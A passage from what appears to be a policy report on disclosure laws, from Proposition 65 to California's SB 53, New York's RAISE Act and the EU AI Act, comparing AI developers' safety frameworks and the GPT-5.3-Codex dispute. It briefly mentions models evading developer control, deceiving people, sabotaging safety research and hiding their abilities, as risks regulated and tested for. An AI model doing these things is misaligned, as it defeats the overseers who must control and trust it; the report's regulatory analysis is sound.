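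The American rule on conflict minerals shows that a filing can be uninformative even when the company has tried to comply. The court ruling on compelled speech left the duty to investigate and report in place, and more than 1,300 companies filed in 2014, the first year. GAO examined a representative sample and found that almost all the companies had asked where their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from. But 67 per cent could not determine whether the minerals came from the Congo region, and none could determine whether the minerals had financed armed groups.

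Many of these companies were several suppliers removed from a mine and did not know the answer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's chain explains this better than cosmetic compliance does, because the failure occurred where the companies had to gather the data. The failure was also partly repairable, as GAO estimated that about half of the companies could determine the origin in the second year, up from 30 per cent in the first. Repeated filing seems to have prompted more questions down the supply chain, although knowing which country a metal came from still does not establish who profited from it.

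### Filed but unused: the fertiliser depot in West, Texas

In early 2013, a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, had a chemical inventory on file under the 1986 right-to-know Act. The inventory listed up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode in a fire. On 17 April the depot caught fire, and volunteer firefighters went to put it out. About 20 minutes after the first report, some of the ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It also damaged a nursing home, an apartment complex and schools.

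The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, later found that the fire department had made no plan for a fire at the depot and that the firefighters had too little training on the explosion hazard. The inventory was a standard form that listed a quantity, and it was meant for the people who most needed it. Neither Edelman nor Krawiec would have predicted trouble, because the company had nothing to gain from the form and had not embellished it.

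The company had to report its ammonium nitrate, but no one had to do anything with the report. The 1986 Act makes local committees plan for accidents with substances listed as "extremely hazardous". The list includes ammonia, which the depot also stored, but not ammonium nitrate. A form that gives only a name and a tonnage is useful to a reader who already knows what 270 tons can do in a fire. Small volunteer departments often have nobody with the time or training to work out the danger, much as Missouri's coordinator had filing cabinets but no staff in 1988.

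The depot had also failed to file a separate report with the Department of Homeland Security, whose chemical security programme required one from places with far less ammonium nitrate. Officials there might have asked more questions if they had received it, but another government already had the information on file.

### Used, with doubtful effect: Proposition 65

California's voters passed Proposition 65 in November 1986. A business with ten or more employees must give a clear warning before it knowingly exposes anyone to a chemical on the state's list of those that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The list has about 900 entries. For a carcinogen, a business need not warn if it can show that lifetime exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people. Private citizens and groups can sue businesses that fail to warn. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation per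 day, and whoever sues may keep a quarter of it.

The business has to prove that the exposure is low, so the safest course is often to put up a warning sign. Testing a product and defending the result in court can cost far more, and a needless warning carries no penalty, so warnings appeared in hotels, car parks and cafés. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, which forms when the beans are roasted, and the state exempted coffee the following year.

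A customer who sees the same warning on almost everything cannot use it to choose. The warning may also leave some people worse informed. Bubb shows how this can happen with data from a survey that asked smokers to guess how many of every 100 smokers would die of a smoking-related illness. The right answer was 50, and only 41.5 per cent guessed too low. A frightening picture on the packet that raised everyone's estimate would bring those smokers closer to the right answer but push the other 58.5 per cent further from it. A cancer warning that does not state how large the risk is is likely to have the same effect.

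Proposition 65 therefore performs badly as a static disclosure, but newer research suggests that it has done better as a dynamic one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Silent Spring Institute, a research group in Massachusetts, interviewed 32 manufacturers and retailers, most of whom said the law had led them to reformulate products. A related analysis of blood and urine samples from across the country found that levels of several chemicals fell both in California and elsewhere after the state listed them.

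Neither result isolates the law's effect, because companies were describing their own motives and other rules and consumer campaigns targeted many of the same chemicals. Some replacements may also be no safer. While levels of bisphenol A, a plastics chemical, were falling in people's bodies, levels of its close relative bisphenol S were rising. Still, what companies said in the interviews fits their incentives well. A company that removes a listed chemical no longer needs the warning or has to fear the lawsuit, so the duty can change a product even if no shopper reads the sign. The expert intermediaries here are lawyers with a financial interest in finding violations.

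### What the failures have in common

Four features recur in these cases, though not every case has all of them: the disclosure is free-form text, it has no named user, no one seriously checks its content, and penalties apply only for failing to file.

| Duty | Form | Intended user | Check on content | What brings a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring-software audits | Standard ratios, posted anywhere on the employer's site | Job applicants | City review that missed most problems | Missing audit or notice |
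| Modern slavery statements | Free-form prose | None named | None required | Not publishing |
| Chemical inventories | Standard form | Planners and firefighters | Little routine checking | Not filing properly |
| Proposition 65 warnings | Short standard warning | Anyone exposed | Private lawsuits | Not warning |

Free-form text weakens disclosure most when companies describe their own diligence, because a careful company and a careless one can write the same sentences. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises a similar concern about California's rules for AI developers, which require quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed. Standard forms don't guarantee informative disclosure either, as the inventory in West and the Proposition 65 warning show.

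A disclosure law needs a user who can understand the filing and has a reason to open it. Naming a user did not achieve this in New York or in West, Texas. New York's law chose job applicants, who could seldom find the audits and could not have interpreted them. In West, the firefighters had a right to the form but no duty to plan and few means to do so. Proposition 65 created a user with a reason to act by letting people sue and keep part of the penalty, but it also led to some opportunistic lawsuits and a great many warning signs.

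These laws are most alike in what they penalize. In New York, an employer with a terrible impact ratio breaks the law only if it fails to disclose the ratio. In Britain, a company may lawfully report that it has done nothing about slavery, and in California nobody is penalized for warning too much. Each rule gives companies a reason to produce a document but little reason to make it informative. New York's rule also gives employers with the worst results a reason not to disclose them.

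None of these features makes failure certain. The Toxics Release Inventory had little official checking and no penalty for releasing too much, but its comparable figures let outsiders do some of the agency's work. Without such figures, someone with the power to investigate beyond the document has to do the checking, and in New York that checking began two years late.

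## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and to whom?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the developers of the most capable AI models to explain in writing how they assess and limit serious risks. California makes them publish most of these explanations. The EU collects more detail, but most of it goes only to officials. The EU duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, while those in New York and Illinois begin in January 2027.

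### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to have an outside firm audit them every year. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

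After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its author, state senator Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 drops the earlier bill's ban on risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its audit. It still requires developers to write and follow a safety plan, report the worst incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers, and it adds a report they must publish with each new model. It also still uses computing power to determine which models it covers, despite Newsom's objection to the earlier bill.

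### One model under SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore qualify as large because of its parent company's revenue.

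Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
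- evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm that builds up over many separate incidents, such as damage to users' mental health, falls outside this definition.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. For five months only its own engineers use the model, and then the company sells access to the public. In tests, the model gives novices useful help with one step in making a biological weapon, so before release the company adds a filter to block requests for such help.

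The company must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The law does not specify the danger thresholds or the tests. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

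A company does not have to publish a report on a model while only its engineers use it, because that duty starts when the company makes the model available to outsiders. But it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if the company informs the office in writing. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Because the duty covers "any assessment", officials learn only about the risks that the company decided to assess.

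By the day of release, the company must publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer has to state:

- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A customer could find most of this on an ordinary product page. The useful information comes from large frontier developers, which must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and whatever else they did to follow the framework. They may put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. The company in the example would have to summarise what it found about biological weapons, but a few sentences would probably be enough, since the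 law does not require it to disclose test scores or the tests themselves.

### Redactions, false statements and fines

SB 53 lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

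These rules are much looser than those of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), under which a factory may withhold only a chemical's name and must justify doing so to the EPA. An AI developer decides for itself what to remove. SB 53 does not require the developer to send the full version to the state, and it gives outsiders no procedure for challenging a redaction. AI developers do have a better reason for some secrecy than factories do, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one.

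Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban extends beyond the required documents, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it does not prohibit documents that are accurate but vague.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the money. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still publish the basic transparency report, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

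SB 53 goes beyond pure disclosure because it fines developers for breaking their own frameworks. New York City's rules on hiring software penalise employers for not posting an audit, but not for what the audit shows. In California, an AI developer that publishes a promise to test every model before release and then skips the tests has broken the law. But the developer chooses what to promise, and a company that commits to specific tests and deadlines gives the attorney general more to enforce than one that says it will test "as appropriate".

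### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York also started with a stricter text. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that these amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They also defined large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of by computing power.

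The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendments, copies most of SB 53 word for word. One small change is that a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects in its framework. A developer also needs the state's agreement to file its internal-use summaries less often than quarterly. New York gives developers less time to report incidents than SB 53 does.

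The larger difference is that New York is setting up an office to run the system, within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large frontier developers will share the cost of the office. Each must file a statement naming its owners and contacts before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The filing requirement resembles a licence, but the office cannot turn a developer away on the grounds that its model is unsafe.

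The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. It may also write rules, including ones that require developers to report or publish more, so the New York duty could become more demanding without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over what developers publish.

Illinois was the third state to adopt the template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a mandatory outside audit the most notable addition, which revives an idea that California dropped with SB 1047. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed starts the ownership filings in January 2027 but delays the framework and the audit until January 2028. It also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. That would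 let researchers collect the summaries automatically, but vague summaries would still be hard to compare.

### What the EU's regulator sees

The EU AI Act has two tiers of duties. Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

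The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the first tier's disclosures to three audiences. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request technical documentation on how a provider trained and tested its model. Companies that want to build the model into their own products receive enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The public gets a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models need not make the first two disclosures unless the model has systemic risk.

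The technical documentation must include some figures, such as the number of parameters in the model, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The Code of Practice, which sets out one way of complying with the Act, includes a standard form for this documentation. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) has providers keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request, but only encourages them to consider publishing any of it.

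Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from cyberattack, but gives little detail on what they must write down. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) provides that detail. Companies that sign it agree to give the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk before putting the model on the market.

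In the example, the Model Report would contain far more about the biological weapons tests than the Californian transparency report. The company would have to:

- justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- supply all the test results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how it ran and scored the tests;
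- include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- describe its safeguards and their limitations;
- attach any available reports by outside evaluators, or explain why it used none;
- outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples let an official read what the model wrote and judge whether the company's summary is fair. The company chooses the tests but not which five answers to show.

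The AI Office receives the report unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. It must provide an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

The Code also covers a wider range of harms than the American laws do. It tells companies to consider risks to public mental health, non-discrimination and democratic processes, among others, when they decide which systemic risks to assess.

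### What the European public sees

Companies that sign the safety chapter have to publish only summaries of their framework and Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments for every new frontier model, whereas the European rules may not require one.

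The difference may be small in practice, because a developer that sells the same model in both places will already have published a transparency report for California. Journalists and researchers can read the public summary, and the AI Office can check it against the full results. But the Code doesn't commit the office to making this comparison, and the office must keep what it receives confidential.

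Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show another adequate way of meeting them.

The AI Act's duties on model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, its AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions about their risk assessments, according to a European Commission guide to the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

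The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, 3 per cent would be $60 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows fines for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. The word "incomplete" covers accurate but evasive documents, which California's ban on false statements would not.

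Whether the AI Office can use these powers depends on its staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found that the office's planned staffing and budget looked inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Training data

California and the EU also require developers to disclose what data they trained their models on. These duties apply to many more companies because they do not depend on the risk of catastrophe.

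California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and made publicly available to Californians. According to a CalMatters summary, developers had to post documentation on their training data by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before releasing a new or substantially modified system. The documentation must describe the data at a high level, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

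In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a common template. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, one aim of the summary is to show what data went into training, including copyrighted text. Publishers and artists who want to know whether a company used their work therefore have an obvious reason to read it. Few members of the public have such a direct interest in a frontier AI framework.

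xAI sued California over AB 2013 in late December 2025, days before the disclosure duty began. It argued that details of its training data are trade secrets, that forcing their publication takes its property without compensation, and that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak. This is consistent with its choice in Europe, where it declined to sign only the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright.

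The trade-secret argument has some force. A TRI report shows what chemicals a factory released, but a list of data sources is closer to revealing part of how the product is made. California could reply that AB 2013 requires a general description, which need not let a rival copy the model. The compelled-speech argument looks weaker against AB 2013 than against SB 53, because the sources of a dataset are a matter of fact, while a company's views on catastrophic risk are closer to the contested opinions at issue in X's case against California.

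### The federal position

No federal law places a general duty on frontier developers to publish safety documents. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials could learn more from this access than from a written summary, but it would not give the public any documents to read.

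A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law in 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for others "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

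Others in Washington have tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In the order, he objected to "50 discordant State" standards. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to legislate.

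The states have made that harder by copying one another. Their three laws use nearly identical definitions and require nearly identical documents, so they are not very discordant, and a developer can use much the same framework for all of them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict. Companies could then report incidents under one system, but only once such a standard exists.

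All three American laws that impose these disclosure duties are state laws, so a federal law that overrode them without replacing the duties would leave the country with none. Something similar happened with early cigarette labels, when weak national rules displaced stronger state action.

### The EU's simplification law

The EU revised its AI Act in 2026 through a simplification law called the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The law postponed many rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and others to August 2028.

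None of the eight changes described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reduces what Articles 53 and 55 require of model providers. The new law also strengthens the AI Office by giving it sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It clarifies the office's power to carry out inspections, on site or remotely, and lets it recover some of its costs from companies that break the rules. In 2006, by contrast, the drive to cut paperwork reduced the disclosures that the TRI required.

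### Pounds and procedures

Under the TRI, factories all report quantities in the same unit, whereas under the AI laws developers mostly describe procedures they wrote for themselves.

| | TRI | SB 53 | EU rules for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit reported | Pounds of each chemical, per plant and year | None; prose on the developer's procedures and on each model | No common unit of risk; prose and test results for each model |
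| Standard format | Yes, Form R | No, only lists of subjects to cover | Forms for technical documentation and training data; a list of contents for the Model Report |
| Audience | Everyone | The public; officials only for internal-use summaries | Mainly the AI Office; summaries for the public |
| Threshold | Amount of the chemical handled, and at least ten employees | 10^26 operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
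| Checking | Limited checks by EPA; outsiders compare figures | No routine inspection; the attorney general may sue | The AI Office may demand documents and test the model |
| Maximum penalty | $71,545 a day | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose a model counts as dangerous under one developer's framework if it gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, but under another's only if it helps experts do something new. Both developers could report that their latest model stayed below the threshold. A reader comparing the reports might conclude that the models were equally safe, although the second could be much more dangerous. By contrast, a reader can compare two TRI figures for a solvent because both are in pounds.

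Readers can still compare a developer with its past. Because SB 53 requires an explanation for every material change, a company that raises its danger threshold must do so publicly. This is the law's nearest equivalent to the TRI's yearly figures, which let campaigners check Monsanto's promise. The comparison works only if the original threshold was specific enough for readers to notice the change.

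The EU's rules come closer to the TRI because they require results as well as procedures. But each company largely chooses its own tests, so the AI Office may receive scores that it cannot compare. The figures that would be easiest to standardise are in the technical documentation. Article 53 lets the Commission set common methods for calculating some of them, in order to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable". If it does, officials, but not the public, will be able to compare developers on those figures.

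The American laws share one unit, the number of computing operations used in training, but they use it only to decide who is covered. SB 53 does not require developers to publish it. An outsider who finds no transparency report for a model may be unable to tell whether the developer broke the law or stayed below 10^26 operations. Researchers had the same difficulty with hiring software in New York City. SB 53 does require California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The lists of filers in New York and Illinois should also help.

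The number of operations used to train a model measures an input, like the pounds of solvent a factory uses, so publishing it would not show how dangerous the model is. A model trained with less computing power can be more dangerous than a larger one. There is no agreed unit for catastrophic risk itself, which is a fair reason to ask for prose at first. A legislature that invented a unit too early might repeat the TRI's mistake of counting a pound of mild irritant as equal to a pound of carcinogen.

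It is a weaker defence of having no standard format. In SB 53, the legislature declared that "standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but it left each developer to design its own documents. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be as it implements the law. New York's office can settle the matter for the state by writing a rule.

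## Do the documents AI developers publish tell outsiders anything?

In their first year, the duties to publish safety documents mostly passed the first of the four tests, which is whether companies file at all, while the duties on training data did worse. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reports in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, published new or fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

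The filings are weak evidence that the laws changed anything, because many developers already published such documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with a published safety policy around the time SB 53 took effect. Anthropic welcomed the law because it required what, in the company's view, responsible laboratories already did, and so would prevent developers from quietly abandoning those practices as competition increased.

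### Two companies' documents compared

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep one framework to comply with the law and another of their own. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. It still describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

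Both companies sort their models into tiers of danger. OpenAI has three tiers for chemical and biological weapons. A model in the lowest tier offers little more than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts. A model in the second gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model in the third enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

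A reader can understand these distinctions but cannot check how OpenAI applies them. OpenAI writes that it decides in advance what level of test performance may put a model in a higher tier, but it doesn't list those levels in its description of the tiers. Test results then inform "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI calls its tiers for cyberattacks "measurable thresholds", yet a model reaches the second one when it gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift". OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control are "exploratory".

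OpenAI also does not tie any tier to a particular safeguard. It promises to take "appropriate" measures and not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides what is appropriate and acceptable. Anthropic's compliance framework has tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for sabotage and loss of control. The two companies' lists overlap enough for a reader to compare which dangers each considers, but they have no common scale for comparing how dangerous the models are.

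Developers publish test results in their system cards, which also serve as transparency reports. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 ran to 212 pages, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI had provided far fewer words and benchmarks. Either length is acceptable under SB 53. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology and, for the first time, in cybersecurity, but not in AI self-improvement.

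Length is a poor measure of how informative a card is, but the Future of Life Institute also preferred Anthropic's testing. It said the company's evaluations of autonomous research and scheming were solid, partly because Anthropic had tried hard to draw out what its models could do. Without that effort, a company can report a reassuring score for a dangerous model.

Anthropic says that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and METR have tested its models. OpenAI lists third-party evaluations in its framework among the evidence it may consider when deciding whether a model has reached a higher tier. Both companies make the final decision themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that the large developers' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who has the authority to decide.

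Redactions matter less than one might expect, because a developer only has to redact what it would otherwise have published. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers what the company may redact from the risk reports it publishes voluntarily, and SB 53 makes developers explain what they remove from the documents it requires. But SB 53 does not require test scores, so a company can leave them out of its summary without explaining why.

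### Why a vague framework is safer to publish

SB 53 fines a large developer for breaking its own framework but lets the developer decide what to promise. Suppose a company commits to twenty specific steps before each release, such as running a named test or getting a named committee's approval, and has a 5 per cent chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, it will break its framework in 64 per cent of releases. An equally careful company that promises only three such steps will break its framework in 14 per cent of releases, and one that promises "appropriate testing" will almost never break its framework.

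The most informative framework is therefore the riskiest to publish, so even a careful company has a reason to write less. New York City's hiring audits had a more severe version of this problem, since employers with bad results had a reason to post nothing.

The incentive may be weak in practice. The maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company large enough to face it. A company can also change its framework at any time if it does so openly. Some customers and employees presumably prefer a developer that commits itself to something. But a company would probably fear a public finding that it had broken a safety law more than the fine.

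### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) describes the first public dispute over compliance with SB 53, which began less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards, although the company had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high.

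OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. The model had not shown long-range autonomy in tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed.

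This reply is weak because OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied instead on tests of related abilities. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

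OpenAI did disclose its interpretation in the system card it published with the model. But SB 53 requires companies to announce material changes to their frameworks. If a company can instead resolve an ambiguity in its own favour when it releases a model, it benefits from having written an ambiguous framework. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule before the release.

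California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action is publicly known, so it is still unclear what counts as breaking a framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its own choosing, be honest about it, and change it openly when necessary.

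The dispute shows why developers have an incentive to write vaguely. The Midas Project could make its allegation because OpenAI had linked a specific rating to specific safeguards in a document it wrote before SB 53 existed. The framework OpenAI published to comply with SB 53, three months after the dispute, contains no such link in its account of tiers and safeguards, so the same allegation would be much harder to make under it. This does not prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid liability, because it also had to prepare a public summary for the EU before enforcement began in August, and a single text that serves two legal systems is likely to be general.

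### Anthropic's revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement's organisers criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in this revision. The change does not by itself show that SB 53 had made firm promises too risky.

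The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the legal position is not, because Anthropic had moved its SB 53 obligations into the separate compliance framework two months earlier. Departing from the voluntary policy would therefore not in itself have broken the law's rule on frameworks. At most, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might have applied if Anthropic had left a promise in the policy that it did not intend to honour.

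Competition is a more likely explanation. The new policy includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and a company that pauses alone may lose ground without making the world safer. Anthropic (2026) said it revised the policy because it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy provides for regular risk reports and external reviewers, and sets rules for how Anthropic selects the reviewers and what access they get. Readers may therefore learn more about Anthropic's models but have fewer firm promises to hold it to.

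Frequent revision also predates the law. Anthropic had issued four versions of its policy by May 2025, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0. SB 53 may have encouraged companies to separate what they promise from what they can be fined for. If so, the voluntary document will be more interesting to read, but companies will have more reason to keep the legal one accurate. An outsider who wants to know whether a company broke the law must first find out which document is binding.

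### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Most of the evidence on whether developers have become more open predates the new disclosure duties. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a Stanford-led research team, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition.

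The fall in scores overstates how much companies cut back their disclosures, because the 2025 edition changed many of the indicators and added several companies. Scores also depend partly on how much effort companies put into the assessment. Companies that prepared their own reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher, and a company could gain points by pointing out disclosures that an outsider would have missed. Those gains are still informative, because they show that some disclosures are too hard to find to be of much use to the public.

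The differences between companies may be more reliable than the trend. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM and Writer, were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The index's researchers suggest that these five want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one.

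That is a problem for SB 53, which sets a minimum and leaves the rest to the company. The index appeared in December 2025, just before the law took effect, so a later edition could use it as a baseline. Its scores measure openness, not safety, so a company could earn points for disclosing that it does very little.

### Training data in California

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post twelve things about their training data, including its size and when they collected it. Its supporters wanted to help Californians make informed choices about AI products. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, trace how the bill changed after industry groups objected that it was vague, hard to comply with and a threat to trade secrets. Legislators reduced "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", let companies give general ranges instead of exact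 quantities, and added exemptions. The final law contains no enforcement provisions of its own.

The resulting statements are brief and general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic (AI-generated) data. It gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens" (short pieces of text that a model processes). Google posted one short statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

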